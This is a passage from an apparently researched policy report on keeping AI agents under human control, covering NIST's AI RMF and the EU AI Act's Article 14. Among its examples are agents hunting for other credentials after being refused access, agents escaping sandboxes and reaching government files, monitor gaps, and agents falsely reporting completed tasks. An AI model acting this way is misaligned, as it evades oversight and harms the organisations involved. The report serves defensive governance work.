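Several of the comments say that at least one such limit should be a fixed rule outside the AI model. The main threat they describe is text in a web page or document that diverts an agent from its user's instructions. Two research organisations cited attacks that had got past the models' own defences more than 90% of the time. Auto mode is separate from the agent, but it is also an AI model and can misjudge an action. A fixed rule, such as a bank account's €500 limit on each transfer, applies without any such judgement.

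Each agent also needs its own identity. If a benefits office lets an agent use an employee's login, it can't tell from its records which actions were hers and which were the agent's, and it can't lock out the agent without locking her out too. If the agent has its own identity, the office can see what it did and revoke its credentials, the digital keys that give it access. Many comments to NIST ask for verifiable identities and for revocation that works at machine speed.

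Revoking an agent's access fails if the agent can find other credentials. Anthropic describes an agent that was refused access partway through a task and began looking for other credentials on the computer. An organisation therefore has to keep unrelated credentials out of the agent's reach. It can also issue credentials that expire after an hour, so access ends even if nobody remembers to revoke it.

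The comments to NIST are recommendations and don't prove that the measures work. Some of the companies that submitted comments also sell the products they recommend. Wallsten and Lam point out that several want their own approach to identity to become the foundation for everyone else's, which would give the winner a lasting commercial advantage. The case for least privilege is stronger than the case for any particular product, because an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have.

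### Approval for the few actions that matter

Permissions alone can't adequately control an agent whose job includes consequential actions. An agent that renews contracts must be able to commit money. The software company Docusign warned NIST about an agent renewing a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. Several companies proposed requiring human approval for such actions and using other controls for the rest.

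Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in a similar way. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files within its project, because the user can review and reverse the changes. Most other actions go to the model that checks them. If that model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends.

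A hypothetical benefits office uses an agent that takes 400 actions a day. An officer who spent two minutes reviewing each one would need more than 13 hours, so the office requires approval only for the 20 actions that could do serious or lasting harm. It limits the other 380 through permissions, and the officer checks a random 10% of them afterwards.

| | Approval required | Permissions and sampling |
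|---|---|---|
| **Actions a day** | 20 | 380 |
| **Examples** | Stop a payment, change bank details, send a file to another agency | Read a case file, draft a letter, propose an appointment |
| **Main safeguard** | The action takes effect only after the officer approves it | The agent's account allows nothing else, and the office can reverse the action |
| **Officer's work** | 20 actions × 10 minutes = 200 minutes | 38 actions × 2 minutes = 76 minutes |

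The officer now spends 276 minutes on this, about a third of the original time, and can take five times as long over each important decision. The agent's account must not be able to stop a payment without her approval. Otherwise, the arrangement depends on the agent recognising which actions need her approval.

Sampling can find a repeated mistake but rarely stops its first occurrence. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake in four of the 380 routine actions every day. The officer's sample has about a 35% chance of including at least one of the four on a given day, and an 88% chance over five days. If she notices only 60% of the mistakes she sees, her chance of discovering the problem within five days falls to about 71%. By the end of the fifth day, the agent has made 20 mistakes. The office should therefore put an action in the routine group only if it can still correct the action weeks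 later.

The office also has to look at the agent's actions as a whole. A weekly comparison of waiting times could reveal that the agent gives disabled claimants later appointments than other people. A random sample of individual letters might not reveal this, just as no single refusal revealed the problem with the students. Limits on totals also help, because an agent that may spend €100 without approval could otherwise do so 50 times.

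Fewer approvals don't guarantee that the officer will consider each one carefully. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The office should show her the evidence and an action's likely consequences, and test her with planted errors. It could also ask her to approve a plan for a whole case, since Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single actions. But users may often reject a plan because they prefer another solution, so the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how well they detect danger.

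### Monitoring, rollback and stopping every copy

While an agent works, software can monitor it for signs of trouble, such as data sent to an unfamiliar destination or a sudden rise in deletions. Elastic, a company that sells monitoring software, proposed to NIST a system that learns an agent's normal behaviour, isolates the agent if it acts suspiciously and reverses its actions before the damage spreads. Other commenters warned that standards for logging agents' actions are still underdeveloped. The organisation also has to decide who responds to an alert and what that person may do without asking for approval.

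Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It works for a file with a saved copy but not for a letter that a claimant has already read. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and that rollback may be impossible after irreversible actions. It is also harder when an agent works across organisations, because a benefits office can restore its own database but not a bank's.

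Stopping an agent is harder when it has started other agents or scheduled work for later. In one internal incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed hundreds of processors' worth of training work. Auto mode intervened before the commands ran. If someone had only closed the agent's window, the queued deletions might still have gone ahead.

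An organisation needs a current list of every running copy of an agent, the other agents each copy has started, and their credentials and scheduled tasks. To stop them completely, it has to end the running copies, revoke their access, clear the queues and prevent new copies from starting. The stop should not depend on the agents' cooperation, because AI models do not always follow an instruction to stop.

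Suppose an office runs 40 copies of an agent, each taking ten actions a minute. If a stop command reaches only 38 of them, the screen may show that 95% have stopped, but the other two can still take 1,200 actions in the next hour. In a stop drill, the observer should therefore record when the last copy stops.

### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues argue that oversight of agents must happen largely before they act. If a person checks each action, the agent loses the autonomy that made it useful, but if she reviews only overall patterns, she may see the harm too late. They propose anticipatory oversight, which builds on the anticipatory involvement that Baum and Laux describe. A person sets limits in advance, decides when the agent must return control to a human, and revises these rules after inspecting what the agent did.

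They call the rules a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content. For the benefits agent, the purpose might be to prepare claims for a decision. Under the authorisation boundaries, the agent would not be allowed to stop payments. The considerations would include less precise aims, such as not making disabled claimants wait longer than others. The escalation triggers would be situations in which the agent must hand over a case, such as when two documents contradict each other or a claimant mentions eviction.

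A manager who delegates to an employee doesn't have to write all this down, because the employee has absorbed much of it through training and experience and can ask when something is unclear. Baum and colleagues think people can't rely on an agent to share this background. They accept that nobody can list every relevant consideration at the start, so they want the person to keep improving the rules. The researcher in their example might not realise how much she cares about seeing her students until she reads the week's refusals.

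Under this approach, the person who set the agent's rules owes an explanation if the agent causes harm within the area she was supposed to protect, even if she did everything properly. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If she set reasonable rules but the system didn't follow them, the provider has to answer for that failure.

The organisation could write impressive rules, hold regular inspections and still change nothing about how the agent behaves. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk of an illusion of control, but argue that their approach makes the illusion easier to identify. The rules must give reasons, somebody must be able to compare them with the agent's actions, and the person in charge remains answerable whether or not she followed the formal steps. They would postpone the use of any system that can't support such rules, their inspection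 and their timely revision.

Their reply is persuasive only if someone independent makes the comparison. They cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks they had not completed, so an inspector can't rely on the agent's own account. Their argument is also philosophical, and they have not tested whether people who follow it prevent more harm. It covers one person supervising one or more agents, but not groups of agents that negotiate with each other or cases where several people share control.

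### Can people read and halt an agent in time?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let people monitor, override and stop those systems. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this requirement assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to halt the agent or reverse its actions. Agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to do this, especially when several interact, and people have limited insight into how agents reach decisions.

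They also doubt that emergency switches will work reliably. As they describe it, such a switch shuts down a system when certain events occur, so somebody has to predict those events. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may do something nobody predicted. The same objection applies to the escalation triggers in anticipatory oversight.

The objection is strongest against triggers that describe a particular fault. A person can press a stop button without having predicted the problem, but must still notice it in time. General limits, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted destinations or credentials that expire every hour, restrict an agent whatever has gone wrong. They can't prevent harm that stays within the limits, as in the students' case.

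Baum and colleagues think anticipatory oversight can satisfy Article 14, because inspection helps people understand the system and the triggers bring a person back when intervention is necessary. The two papers agree that continuous human review of agents won't work, but they disagree about whether another form of oversight can meet the existing duty. If an agent takes an irreversible action within seconds, only a limit or an approval requirement set beforehand can satisfy the time inequality.

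Gardhouse and colleagues also identify a gap between the duties of providers and deployers. A provider must design the system for oversight and can specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must assign competent people and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige it to carry out all the measures the provider specifies. This is a serious weakness for agents because the deployer usually decides which accounts, files and payments an agent can access.

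### Detection, notice and the pauses of 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how long detection can take. On 18 June 2026 an agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The government therefore could not investigate the access or warn anyone affected for twelve weeks. A stop button at OpenAI would not have helped during the first six weeks, because nobody there knew about the access.

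OpenAI also took about a week to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its agents. Hugging Face had no authority over the agents, and OpenAI, which did, didn't yet know it needed to intervene. Agent identities that outsiders could verify, and that the agents couldn't hide or change, might have shortened the delay by letting Hugging Face know whom to call.

OpenAI then began a broad review of its models' activity. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Because the review began after a serious incident, these notices are better evidence that the company can reconstruct events than that it can detect them as they happen.

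In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the pause was the company's second in three months. In both cases, control was exercised by the organisation. No operator was approving individual actions, but OpenAI's managers had the authority to halt the work and used it.

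OpenAI used the September pause to test its defences by having teams of agents try to escape from restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them reach the internet and communicate with each other when they were supposed to be isolated. The company says it fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

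OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower claim than saying there was no such route. On 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

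## Does NIST's AI Risk Management Framework contain a direct counterpart?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) has no direct counterpart to a principle of human control. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards, published version 1.0 of this voluntary guidance in January 2023. The framework lists accountability and transparency among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, but not human control. Several of its more detailed items do cover parts of human control, including MANAGE 2.4, which covers the ability to stop a system.

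### Seven characteristics and four functions

The first part of the framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. The second part, the Core, lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups them into four functions: Govern (policies, roles and culture), Map (the system's purpose and whom it may affect), Measure (testing and monitoring) and Manage (the response to risks). The functions contain 19 categories, which divide into 72 subcategories. MANAGE 2.4, for example, is the fourth subcategory in the second category of Manage.

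Accountability and transparency together form one of the seven characteristics, each of which has its own item in the Measure function. The item for accountability and transparency is MEASURE 2.8, under which an organisation examines and documents the risks associated with both. Accountability also has its own category, GOVERN 2, about giving the right people the power, responsibility and training to manage risks. Human control has neither a category nor a measurement item.

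NIST's *AI RMF Playbook*, a companion document of optional suggestions for each subcategory, does include measuring and documenting human oversight. But that suggestion is listed under MEASURE 2.8, which covers transparency and accountability.

The first part of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* briefly mentions human control when describing safe systems. It refers to the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour, or to have a human intervene. It treats this as one practical means to safety, alongside others such as simulation and real-time monitoring.

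Only three of the framework's 72 subcategories refer to people overseeing a system. Across all 72, "override" appears once, and "control" appears only in the sense of a measure against risk, such as a policy. But as with the OECD's principles, the framework can address human control without having a heading for it.

### NIST's comparison with other principles

NIST's *Crosswalk*, a table from January 2023, matches the seven characteristics to items in four documents: the OECD principles, the EU AI Act as then proposed, Executive Order 13960 on the US government's own use of AI, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. No row or entry mentions human oversight. The nearest entry is the OECD's "human-centered values and fairness", which NIST matched to fairness.

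At least three of the four documents addressed human control in passages that NIST could have listed. The proposed EU Act had an article on human oversight. The last of the Blueprint's five principles covered human alternatives, consideration and fallback. The executive order directed agencies to maintain mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI applications that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use, and NIST used almost the same words in MANAGE 2.4.

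The crosswalk omits these provisions because its rows are NIST's seven characteristics, and the provisions match none of them. Their absence is therefore not independent evidence that NIST considered human control unimportant. The crosswalk also leaves out the framework's four functions. If NIST had compared those functions' subcategories instead, it could have matched MANAGE 2.4 to the executive order almost word for word.

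### What the closest subcategories require

Seven subcategories come closest to human control. To meet them, an organisation needs a document, an assigned role, a working capability or a test, depending on the subcategory.

| Subcategory | Subject | Document | Assigned role | Working capability | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GOVERN 3.2** | Roles in using and overseeing AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
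| **MAP 2.2** | The system's knowledge limits, and how people may use and oversee its output | Yes | No | No | No |
| **MAP 3.4** | Operators' proficiency | Yes | No | No | An assessment, with no set standard |
| **MAP 3.5** | Processes for human oversight | Yes | No | No | An assessment, with no set standard |
| **MEASURE 2.6** | Safety, including safe failure | No | No | Yes, but of the system | Yes |
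| **MANAGE 2.4** | Superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **MANAGE 4.1** | Monitoring after deployment, including appeal and override | Yes, a plan | No | Yes | No |

An organisation can mostly meet the four subcategories from Govern and Map through documentation. Under GOVERN 3.2, an organisation has policies that define and differentiate people's roles and responsibilities. A benefits office could meet it with a page stating that caseworkers use the model's scores and a duty officer oversees the model. This reduces the chance that two overseers will each leave the work to the other. But the page could make the officer responsible for the model without giving her the authority to stop it.

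NIST's Playbook adds proficiency standards and training for overseers, and policies to address known difficulties people have when working with AI. In it, NIST also suggests that organisations document how far they have clarified "delegated authorities", which would cover the officer's power to act. The reading list for GOVERN 3.2 includes Elish's paper on moral crumple zones and Green's critique of human oversight. NIST was therefore aware that organisations can blame people who lack power and rely on reviewers who miss errors, although the subcategory doesn't address either problem.

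MAP 2.2 is about transparency for the overseer. The organisation documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help them decide what to do. The Playbook also suggests testing how people and the system work together under conditions close to real use.

MAP 3.4 and MAP 3.5 both concern processes that the organisation has "defined, assessed, and documented". Assessment could mean measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch, or confirming that the written procedure is up to date. The Playbook supports the first, more demanding reading. For critical, high-stakes and high-risk systems, NIST considers it "of vital importance" to evaluate the effectiveness of oversight procedures before deployment. It also suggests retesting them after extensive changes, but sets no minimum performance for overseers.

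For MAP 3.4, NIST suggests certifying operators and identifying system features that could trigger selective adherence, people's tendency to follow advice when it fits what they already believe. NIST also argues that when professionals such as physicians use AI, the challenge is to draw on their expertise in their own field rather than to teach them about AI. That expertise helps, but doctors in the trials still followed wrong advice, so an organisation would have to test both their medical knowledge and their ability to oversee AI.

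Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation regularly tests the system and demonstrates that it is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can "fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond its knowledge limits. The safety metrics include response times for failures. MEASURE 2.6 therefore covers safe fallback and part of the timing problem.

But MEASURE 2.6 is about the system's safety, so software that shuts itself down could meet it even if no person could stop the software. MEASURE 2.6 also sets no maximum response time. In the invented payment system from earlier, the operator needs 27 seconds to stop transfers that become irreversible after five. The system's owner could report the 27 seconds accurately and would have to act on the figure only if the resulting losses exceeded the organisation's own risk tolerance.

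The Playbook's suggestions for MEASURE 2.6 come close to a stop drill. They include practising incident response plans and measuring response times. The reading list includes Chaos Monkey, a Netflix program that shuts down parts of a live service at random so engineers can see whether the rest keeps working.

### The power to stop and to override

MANAGE 2.4 is the closest match to human control in the framework. An organisation meets it only if it has working mechanisms "in place and applied" to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. The organisation must also have made specific people responsible for doing so, and they must understand that responsibility.

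The condition about intended use is too narrow, because a system can work as intended and still need to be stopped. For example, UWV's tracking of Dutch unemployment claimants served its purpose but, according to government lawyers, breached privacy law. NIST's Playbook gives wider grounds for stopping a system, including risks above the organisation's tolerance, measures that can't meet legal requirements, and an approaching risk that nobody can reduce in time.

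MANAGE 2.4 doesn't require the mechanism to work before harm occurs, and it doesn't mention testing. A benefits office could satisfy its wording with a procedure that takes two days, even if the bank carries out the model's orders in four hours. The Playbook partly fills the gap on testing. Under MANAGE 2.3, which concerns previously unknown risks, NIST suggests that organisations verify their processes for deactivating systems.

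The Playbook gives more detail on what should happen before and after a system is stopped. It suggests that organisations set thresholds in advance for bypassing or deactivating a system, plan backup systems, and consider the effects on other systems that depend on it. Afterwards, they should preserve evidence, look for the root cause, and apply criteria for putting the system back into use. The Playbook thus touches on when operation may resume, which no instrument in Perez's survey fully settled, but it leaves each organisation to choose the criteria.

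MANAGE 2.4 concerns whole systems. Control over individual outputs comes under MANAGE 4.1, the only subcategory that contains the word "override". Under this subcategory, an organisation carries out a plan for monitoring the system after deployment, which includes mechanisms for appeal, override, decommissioning, incident response and recovery. The subcategory doesn't specify who may override an output or how quickly the override must take effect. The Playbook's nine suggestions for MANAGE 4.1 cover monitoring, testing the system by attacking it, sharing information about errors and similar tasks, but none is about overrides or appeals.

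### Human-AI configurations

NIST uses the term "human-AI configurations", which appears in GOVERN 3.2, in several ways, though it seems to describe only how people and machines divide control. In its suggestions for GOVERN 3.2, NIST defines them as configurations in which a mainly human team treats an AI system as a team member. Under MAP 3.4, they range from fully autonomous to fully manual. The system may decide by itself, leave the decision to a human expert or provide an additional opinion.

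Appendix C of the framework describes the same range of human oversight. NIST accepts that some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, may not need oversight, while others do. It adds that people and AI together can be more biased than either alone, or can perform better if the organisation takes their differences into account. The appendix presents these as matters for further research and doesn't specify which decisions a person must be able to stop.

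NIST AI 600-1, a 2024 profile that adapts the framework to generative AI, lists "human-AI configuration" as one of 12 risks. This risk includes automation bias, treating a system as if it were human, becoming emotionally attached to it, relying on it too much and rejecting it without good reason. These problems can make someone worse at overseeing a system, but they are separate from whether she has the power to intervene. A company could train its staff not to trust a chatbot too much and still have nobody on duty who could switch it off.

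The profile suggests four actions for MANAGE 2.4, including criteria for deactivating a generative system and procedures for escalating incidents that meet those criteria. It suggests none for MAP 3.5, which covers processes for human oversight. The profile focuses on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents, which may explain the gap.

### The 2023 crosswalk to AI Verify

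AI Verify is a voluntary testing scheme that Singapore announced in 2022. Companies use it to assess their AI systems against 11 principles, including transparency, accountability, and human agency and oversight. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority matched AI Verify's checks to the 19 categories of the AI RMF (NIST, 2023). The checks on accountability match 15 categories, those on transparency match 14, and those on human agency and oversight match 13.

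By this count, human oversight is spread across the framework about as widely as the other two principles. If having scattered parts meant that the framework lacked human control, it would lack accountability too. But the 13 matches don't show that the framework covers human control, because a check on human oversight may have little to do with the power to intervene.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the wording of the checks in *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements*. The table groups the 13 matched categories by check. "Part" means the crosswalk matches only one element of the check.

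| AI Verify check | What the company does | Matched AI RMF categories |
|---|---|---|
| **10.1** | Trains the people who use, review and sponsor the system, and gives them tools and information for oversight | GOVERN 1 (part), GOVERN 2, MAP 3, MEASURE 2 (part), MEASURE 4 |
| **10.2** | Takes "oversight and control measures" suited to a self-learning or autonomous system | GOVERN 3 (part), MAP 3, MANAGE 2 |
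| **10.3** | Reviews models before putting them into production | MAP 3, MEASURE 4 |
| **10.4** | Decides how and how often to retest the system | MAP 3, MAP 5, MEASURE 1 (part), MEASURE 3 (part), MANAGE 4 |
| **10.5** | Makes sure the accountable people have considered how the system benefits human decision-making | MAP 2, MAP 3, MAP 5, MEASURE 4, MANAGE 1, MANAGE 4 |

Only check 10.2 mentions control. It matches three categories, but its match with GOVERN 3 is based on a single element, a mechanism that detects inputs unlike the training data. Such a mechanism could warn an overseer but doesn't give her the power to act. Therefore, only two of the 19 categories, MAP 3 and MANAGE 2, fully match oversight and control measures. Ten others match only checks on training, information, review, retesting or the system's benefits.

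Counting only check 10.2 may be too strict, because AI Verify places some relevant checks under other principles, such as planning a backup system under safety. But the wider count is too broad. MANAGE 4 contains the NIST framework's only reference to overrides, yet the crosswalk matches it to checks on retesting and on the system's benefits, neither of which involves overriding anything.

MANAGE 2, the category that contains MANAGE 2.4, is the only one matched to human oversight but to neither transparency nor accountability. This is weak evidence that stopping a system is a separate matter from explaining it or answering for it. Among the three principles, MAP 4, which covers the risks of a system's components, is likewise matched only to accountability. Chance alone could also explain the result for MANAGE 2. If the same numbers of matches were spread at random and independently across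 the 19 categories, about one category would be expected to match only human oversight (19 × (13/19) × (5/19) × (4/19) ≈ 0.7).

### The 2025 crosswalk

A second crosswalk classifies stopping a system differently. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) matches 212 suggested actions from NIST's generative AI profile to AI Verify, which by then also covered generative AI. It matches all four actions for MANAGE 2.4 and four of the five for GOVERN 3.2 to accountability. Overall, 66 actions match accountability, seven match transparency, and only one matches human agency and oversight. That action is about monitoring and documenting cases in which a person or another system overrides the AI.

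The two crosswalks don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2023 table compares broad categories while the 2025 table compares specific actions, many of which concern procedures that someone must be responsible for. But they show how much the result depends on labels. FPF's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* says that AI Verify defines accountability as "proper management oversight" during development, so a procedure for shutting down a system could reasonably go under either heading.

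Crosswalks help a company that already uses one framework avoid repeating work for another. NIST lists them on its *Crosswalk Documents* page, which cautions that a listing does not imply that either resource comprehensively covers the other. A company can't determine from the number of matches between frameworks whether its people can stop a system.

### Is human control missing or scattered?

The framework is organised by activity, so it could cover human control without giving it a heading. Each part of the definition of control used here has a matching item. Under MANAGE 1.1, managers decide whether to start using a system, and under MAP 3.3 they limit its scope. They can change it under MANAGE 4.1, which includes change management, and stop it under MANAGE 2.4. GOVERN 3.2 identifies the overseers, and the monitoring of systems in use under MEASURE 2.4 gives them signals.

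An organisation that did all of these things thoroughly would have most of what it needs to control a system. In this respect the framework is more practical than UNESCO's principle of human oversight and determination, which doesn't cover stopping a system.

The framework has no requirement that connects these items. The benefits office whose model runs at midnight could name a duty officer under GOVERN 3.2, document her work under MAP 3.5 and give her a working cancel button under MANAGE 2.4. If the bank acts within minutes and she arrives at eight, she still can't prevent a payment from being wrongly stopped. No subcategory calls for comparing the time people need to intervene with the time before harm occurs. The office might discover the problem under MEASURE 2.6, but only if it treats the officer's response as part of the system's safety.

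Spreading human control across several subcategories also makes it easier to leave part of it out. NIST says the Core is not a checklist and that organisations may choose among its categories and subcategories. An office could adopt GOVERN 3.2 and MAP 3.5 but skip MANAGE 2.4. It could then truthfully claim that it uses the AI RMF and has documented its human oversight, even though it had only a written process for watching the model and no way to stop it. An organisation could also leave out accountability, but an outsider could notice that more easily because accountability is a named characteristic in the framework.

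The framework's content can therefore fairly be called a distributed counterpart, though not an equivalent one, but its structure contains no direct counterpart. An organisation that relies on the AI RMF has to add the connection itself. For example, the benefits office could write into its own version of the framework that a named officer must be able to cancel any order before the bank acts on it, and that the office will test this every three months.

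### The revision and the future of GOVERN 3.2

NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* describes version 1.0 as "being revised", and slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March list a revised framework among its upcoming work. NIST's own pages do not confirm some vendors' claims that it has already published a draft of version 2.0.

The slides also quote an instruction in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. This matters for human control because GOVERN 3.2 belongs to a category whose heading begins "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". The category's only other subcategory, GOVERN 3.1, is about making decisions with a diverse team.

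The wording of GOVERN 3.2 itself has nothing to do with diversity, so NIST could keep the subcategory and still follow the instruction. The slides do not mention what will happen to GOVERN 3.2. The other six subcategories closest to human control do not refer to any of the three subjects, so the instruction gives NIST no reason to change them.

Deleting the whole category would remove the only item in Govern that deals with human oversight. MAP 3.5 calls for organisations to set up oversight in line with their Govern policies, but no Govern subcategory would then specifically require those policies. The Playbook's suggestions for MAP 3.4 also rely on GOVERN 3.2 for operators' proficiency standards.

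NIST could instead move GOVERN 3.2 into GOVERN 2, next to the subcategory on roles and responsibilities for managing risk. That would preserve its wording but place human oversight under accountability. Dropping GOVERN 3.2 as a duplicate would be a mistake, because the people who manage an organisation's AI risks are often not the ones who watch a running system. NIST could also keep GOVERN 3 and rewrite it to cover human oversight and control, which would give the principle a heading in the framework for the first time.

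## Which laws and standards make human control a separate requirement?

The European Union's AI Act most clearly makes human control a separate requirement. It has one article on keeping records, another on informing the organisations that use a system, and a third on human oversight, and providers must comply with all three. The Act uses "human oversight" to mean both watching a system and having the power to intervene in it.

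These articles apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The model in the hypothetical benefits office would be high-risk because it can stop people's payments.

### Records, information and oversight in the EU AI Act

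Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) review the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically while it operates. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text of Article 13 in *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*. That article requires the provider to supply instructions and make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

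A provider could deliver complete logs and an excellent manual and still breach Article 14 if its software gives nobody a way to cancel an order. It could also breach Article 13 by providing a working cancel button without explaining when to use it.

The articles also depend on each other. The instructions under Article 13 must describe the oversight measures under Article 14, because an officer can't use a control she doesn't know about. Article 12 helps less to establish whether she could have acted. Its general rule covers events that reveal risks or help people monitor the system, but it doesn't specifically require a record of who had the authority and time to intervene, so a log could comply and still have the gap Janssen describes.

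The AI Act gives human oversight its own article among these requirements but spreads accountability over several provisions. The provider's quality management system must set out the responsibilities of managers and staff, and deployers have separate duties. Authorities can fine providers or deployers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies. NIST's framework instead has a heading for accountability and spreads human oversight over several parts.

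### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to do. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables them to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The first ability is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation for anomalies. At the benefits office, the duty officer might need to know that the model performs badly on self-employed claimants, whose income varies from month to month. She would also need to see how many files it flags each day to notice a sudden jump.

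The officer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. The Pakistani physicians had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, and flawed advice still misled many of them. A provider could arguably meet this requirement with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual. Hiding the model's score until the officer has formed her own view would probably do more against the bias, but Article 14 doesn't prescribe a method.

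An officer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. Suppose the model gives a claimant a score of 80. This could mean that the claimant has an 80% chance of having committed fraud, or that the claimant scored higher than 80% of other claimants. If only 1% of claimants commit fraud, someone who scored higher than 80% of the others may still be very unlikely to have done so. An officer who confuses the two meanings will stop payments to innocent people even if the model works as intended.

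Under the fourth point, she must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She can disregard a recommendation simply by deciding to, but reversing a payment stop requires the bank to act on her correction.

The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This covers the safe fallback as well as the stop, so a provider has not met the requirement if pressing the emergency button leaves a surgical robot's arm moving or a claimant without money for rent.

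Article 14(4) sets no time limit for any of this. The invented payment system has a stop procedure, which may satisfy the last point, but its operator needs 27 seconds to intervene and has only five. A stop that always comes too late is hard to reconcile with Article 14's requirements that oversight be effective, aim at preventing or minimising risks, and be commensurate with the system's autonomy. The Act therefore implies a comparison between the time to intervene and the time to harm, which an assessor has to make explicit. Whether anyone can meet the duty for fast AI agents is disputed, as Gardhouse and colleagues' objection showed.

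### Two people for a biometric match

An additional rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, gives this as an example of the Act specifying how much oversight a particular use needs.

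A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a system produces 1,000 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of those she sees. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 40 of the 1,000 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But some faces are so alike that they would fool almost anybody. If the second reviewer wrongly confirms half of the false matches that fooled the first, 100 get through. The rule also leaves more true matches unconfirmed. If each reviewer confirms 90% of the true matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 81%.

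Requiring them to verify the match separately offers some protection against the second person copying the first. However, the Act's explanatory recitals allow both to work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception because the police and border guards are among the most obvious users of such systems.

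For these systems, Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified the results. Identifying them is more useful for accountability than recording the match alone, but it doesn't show how much time they had to check it.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 puts the rest of the duty on the organisation that uses the system, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, also lists duties to monitor the system, inform the relevant parties of a risk and suspend use. The benefits office would breach Article 26 if it named a duty officer but required her to get a manager's permission for every override, because she would lack the necessary authority.

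Deployers also have transparency duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at their workplace, and public authorities must comply with registration duties. These duties let people know about a system but don't give them the power to stop it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) relaxed a related duty on training. Article 4 of the Act used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now only have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The stricter rule in Article 26 remains, so the people overseeing a high-risk system will still have to be competent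 once that article applies.

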